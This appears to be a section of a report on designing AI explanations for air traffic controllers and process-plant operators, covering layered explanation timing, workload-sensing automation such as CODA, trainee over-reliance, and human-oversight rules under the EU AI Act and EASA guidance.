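A layered design puts the shortest explanation first and lets the operator move on to more detailed ones. Venditti and colleagues based theirs on construal level theory, the psychological theory that people think about distant things abstractly and near things in concrete detail. McDermott and Folds had used it in 2022 to organise information for military command in six layers, from a main claim that takes about ten seconds to read to a full record that takes more than an hour.

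The European project HAIKU applied the idea to six aviation assistants for cockpits, control towers and airports. The paper's example is a tool for the tower at Alicante, Spain, that proposes the order in which aircraft should use the single runway. After early sessions with controllers, the team kept four layers. The last column below applies each layer's reading time to the two converging aircraft, assuming the controller finishes reading before ordering the 20-degree turn.

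| Layer | Content | Intended reading time | Closest approach after reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Overview of expected traffic | Under 5 seconds | At least 9.7 miles |
| 2 | New sequence and main reason for a change | Under 10 seconds | At least 9.5 miles |
| 3 | Data that led to the change | Under 1 minute | At least 7.9 miles |
| 4 | Log of all changes, for debriefing | 1 to 5 minutes | 7.9 miles down to 0 |

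In this conflict, the operator has time to read the second layer but not the fourth. The operator also has time to read the third layer once, but three such readings in a row would take longer than the 2 minutes and 27 seconds for which the turn remains safe.

The short layers depend on leaving out the right information. The Alicante tool uses a learned model to predict when each aircraft will land. A separate optimisation program then orders the aircraft so that the last one finishes using the runway as early as possible. The second layer of the explanation mostly gives the time when an aircraft should use the runway. If two aircraft swap places, it also shows which aircraft now goes first, but it leaves out whether an arrival has slowed down or a departure has started its engines.

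That time is a result of the calculation, so it does little to explain the swap to the controller. Showing it may still be the right choice, because controllers can compare it with their own estimate. A few extra words, such as "arrival slower than expected", would give the cause without adding much reading time.

Venditti and colleagues report early sessions with simple prototypes but no measurements of how long controllers took to read each layer. They planned a final validation for the end of 2025.

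### Adjusting to measured workload

Choosing a layer of explanation or pressing a button takes some of an operator's attention. An automatic system could choose for them, using signals such as brain activity or heart rate. ARTIMATION built a brain-computer interface to switch between levels of explanation in this way. CODA uses a similar estimate of the operator's state to decide how much routine work to take over, and its published rules show what can go wrong.

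CODA rates three things as low (1), medium (2) or high (3): traffic, task load and the controller's need for support, which it infers from body signals and behaviour. It rates each for the present and the near future and combines the two ratings:

$$S_X = w_c X_c + w_p X_p$$

Here X is one of the three indices, c means current, p means predicted, and the two weights add up to 1. The largest of the three scores determines the mode. To avoid constant switching, a score must stay above its threshold for a minimum time, and the threshold for stepping down is lower than the one for stepping up.

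Suppose traffic and task load are both low, so each scores 1, but a faulty sensor makes a calm controller appear exhausted, both now and in the near future. The third score is then 3, which is the largest. If the system is confident in the reading, CODA can move to Proactive-Strong and start taking tasks from someone who doesn't need help. Veyrié and colleagues write elsewhere that a high reading supports this step when traffic or task load is also high. The formula doesn't enforce this condition, although a designer could easily add it.

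A missing or uncertain reading sensibly blocks the step to Proactive-Strong. However, one published rule also sends CODA from Proactive-Light back to Manual when the reading becomes unavailable. If a sensor came loose during a traffic peak, the controller could lose help when it was most useful. Another passage in the paper allows CODA to stay in Proactive-Light, so the designers would have to settle which rule applies.

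In CODA, a false reading affects only routine tasks, and the controller can veto the change. A system that adjusted explanations of conflict advice would be riskier. It could open a storyboard over busy traffic if it wrongly classified the controller as calm, or hide the reason for an unexpected proposal if it wrongly classified the controller as overloaded.

Many reports of overload may be false even with a good detector. Suppose controllers are overloaded 5 per cent of the time, and the detector is right 90 per cent of the time whether or not they are. It then reports overload correctly 4.5 per cent of the time and falsely 9.5 per cent of the time, so about two out of three reports are false. Veyrié and colleagues add that other influences can alter the body signals, that studies disagree about some effects, and that some signals change only after a delay. By the time a delayed signal changes,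 the controller may have dealt with the conflict.

A safer design would use the sensor readings only to postpone optional detail, never to open a long explanation automatically. The "Why?" button and the safety figures would stay on the screen regardless of the readings. The controllers in the CODA workshops were similarly cautious about data on their own state, and wanted a simple fatigue warning with details only on request.

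### Slower work in process plants

Plant operators often have more time to examine explanations. *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries*, a guidebook from the European EXPLAIN project (2022–2025), covers sectors such as chemicals, oil refining and paper. It recommends explanations that operators can explore and question, with dashboards for testing scenarios and correcting the model.

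Suppose a reactor is 12 degrees below its temperature limit and warming by 0.2 degrees a minute. The operator has an hour before it reaches the limit, and a five-minute explanation uses a twelfth of that. The operator can compare today's temperature curve with last month's, ask what would happen if the cooling increased, and call an engineer. In the aircraft example, a five-minute explanation would use all the time left before the collision.

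Correcting the model is slower because, according to the guidebook, retraining a complex model can take hours or days. An operator who reports an error may see the same bad advice, with the same explanation, half an hour later. The display should therefore show that the correction has been recorded but the model hasn't changed yet. The guidebook also warns that operators often don't distinguish between a model and its explanation, so a poor explanation could make them reject a good model.

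A plant operator in an emergency is in the same position as a controller and needs the same short display, for example when the cooling pump fails and the reactor warms by 12 degrees in 40 seconds. Designers should therefore set the length of an explanation by the time available in each situation rather than by the industry.

### Trainees and experts

Instructors already spend much of their time explaining. The controllers Fennedy and colleagues interviewed all considered explanations very important in their training. Instructors pause a simulation, point at the radar screen, and draw the situation afterwards. Some trainees benefit from immediate comments, while others can take them in only after the exercise. Trainees also hesitate to ask questions that might seem foolish, and they might be more willing to press a "Why?" button.

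Trainees may copy the tool before they have formed their own strategies. A trainee who always sees the tool's proposal first gets practice in judging solutions but little in finding them. Students like those in the ARTIMATION trial, who tended to doubt their own solutions, may be especially likely to copy. A persuasive explanation could make this worse by giving trainees a reason to stop looking for alternatives.

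Copying would also make controllers more alike. Three interviewees said that trainers differ in how they explain the same scenario. This can confuse trainees, but it shows them that several solutions may be sound. If a whole class learned from one tool that favoured right turns, they might all pick up the habit, and colleagues would be less likely to notice it in one another.

Neither Fennedy and colleagues nor Veyrié and colleagues tested whether trainees copy a tool. Participants in the CODA workshops raised a related worry that experienced controllers could lose skills if automation did most of their routine work. They recommended moderate use to prevent this.

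An instructor could reduce the risk of copying by having trainees draw their own solution first. The tool would then show its proposal and explain only the differences. To test this, a school could train one group with the tool and another without it, then give both unfamiliar traffic with the tool switched off. If the first group did worse, the explanations would have made them dependent on the tool.

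Experts already know why converging aircraft have to turn, but they need to know where a new tool departs from normal practice. An hour with a collection of the tool's strangest proposals, with the reasons for each, might teach them more than a general course on machine learning.

### What the rules require

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system. Providers must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

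The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but most duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses on the Act's list and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The list includes safety components in the supply of electricity, gas and water, so Article 14 will apply directly to some tools for plant operators.

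The Act's high-risk requirements apply to air traffic control only indirectly. Article 108 amended the EU's basic aviation regulation so that new aviation rules on AI safety components must take those requirements into account. Controllers' tools will therefore have to follow whatever aviation rules result, and the two dates don't determine when.

EASA is preparing those rules. In November 2025 it published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness. EASA describes them as a response to the part of the Act that contains Article 14. According to *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025), a second proposal was due in 2026 to bring the framework into the regulations for each area of aviation. The first 2026 entry in EASA's list of proposals, *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)*, dates from April and concerns aerodromes. EASA's September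 2026 account of its AI work doesn't mention a second AI proposal.

The agency's concept papers are guidance for applicants. Issue 2, from March 2024, covers AI that assists people or works with them under their oversight. The draft of Issue 3 adds advanced automation, in which the human may be remote or absent, and techniques such as reinforcement learning. EASA (2026) accepted comments on the draft until 12 August.

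EASA's guidance allows both positions on timing, because its definition of explainability requires only appropriate detail and timing. A safety figure during the conflict and a full account in the debriefing could together satisfy that definition.

Article 14 requires a design that enables operators to understand the system, but it doesn't require the provider to show that they have passed a test of that understanding. A provider could point to a clear display, a manual and an override button without having asked a controller to predict what the tool would do. EASA's public summary of NPA 2025-07 mentions no such test, although the detailed specifications would be a natural place for one.

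Authorities can still ask for the evidence. EASA's September paper suggests questions they could ask applicants, including how the applicant has handled explanations and training, and whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. A requirement could also come through training rules, since EASA lists the controller licensing regulation among those its AI rulemaking concerns. An authority could then require controllers to identify the tool's typical errors in a simulator before they use the tool with live traffic.
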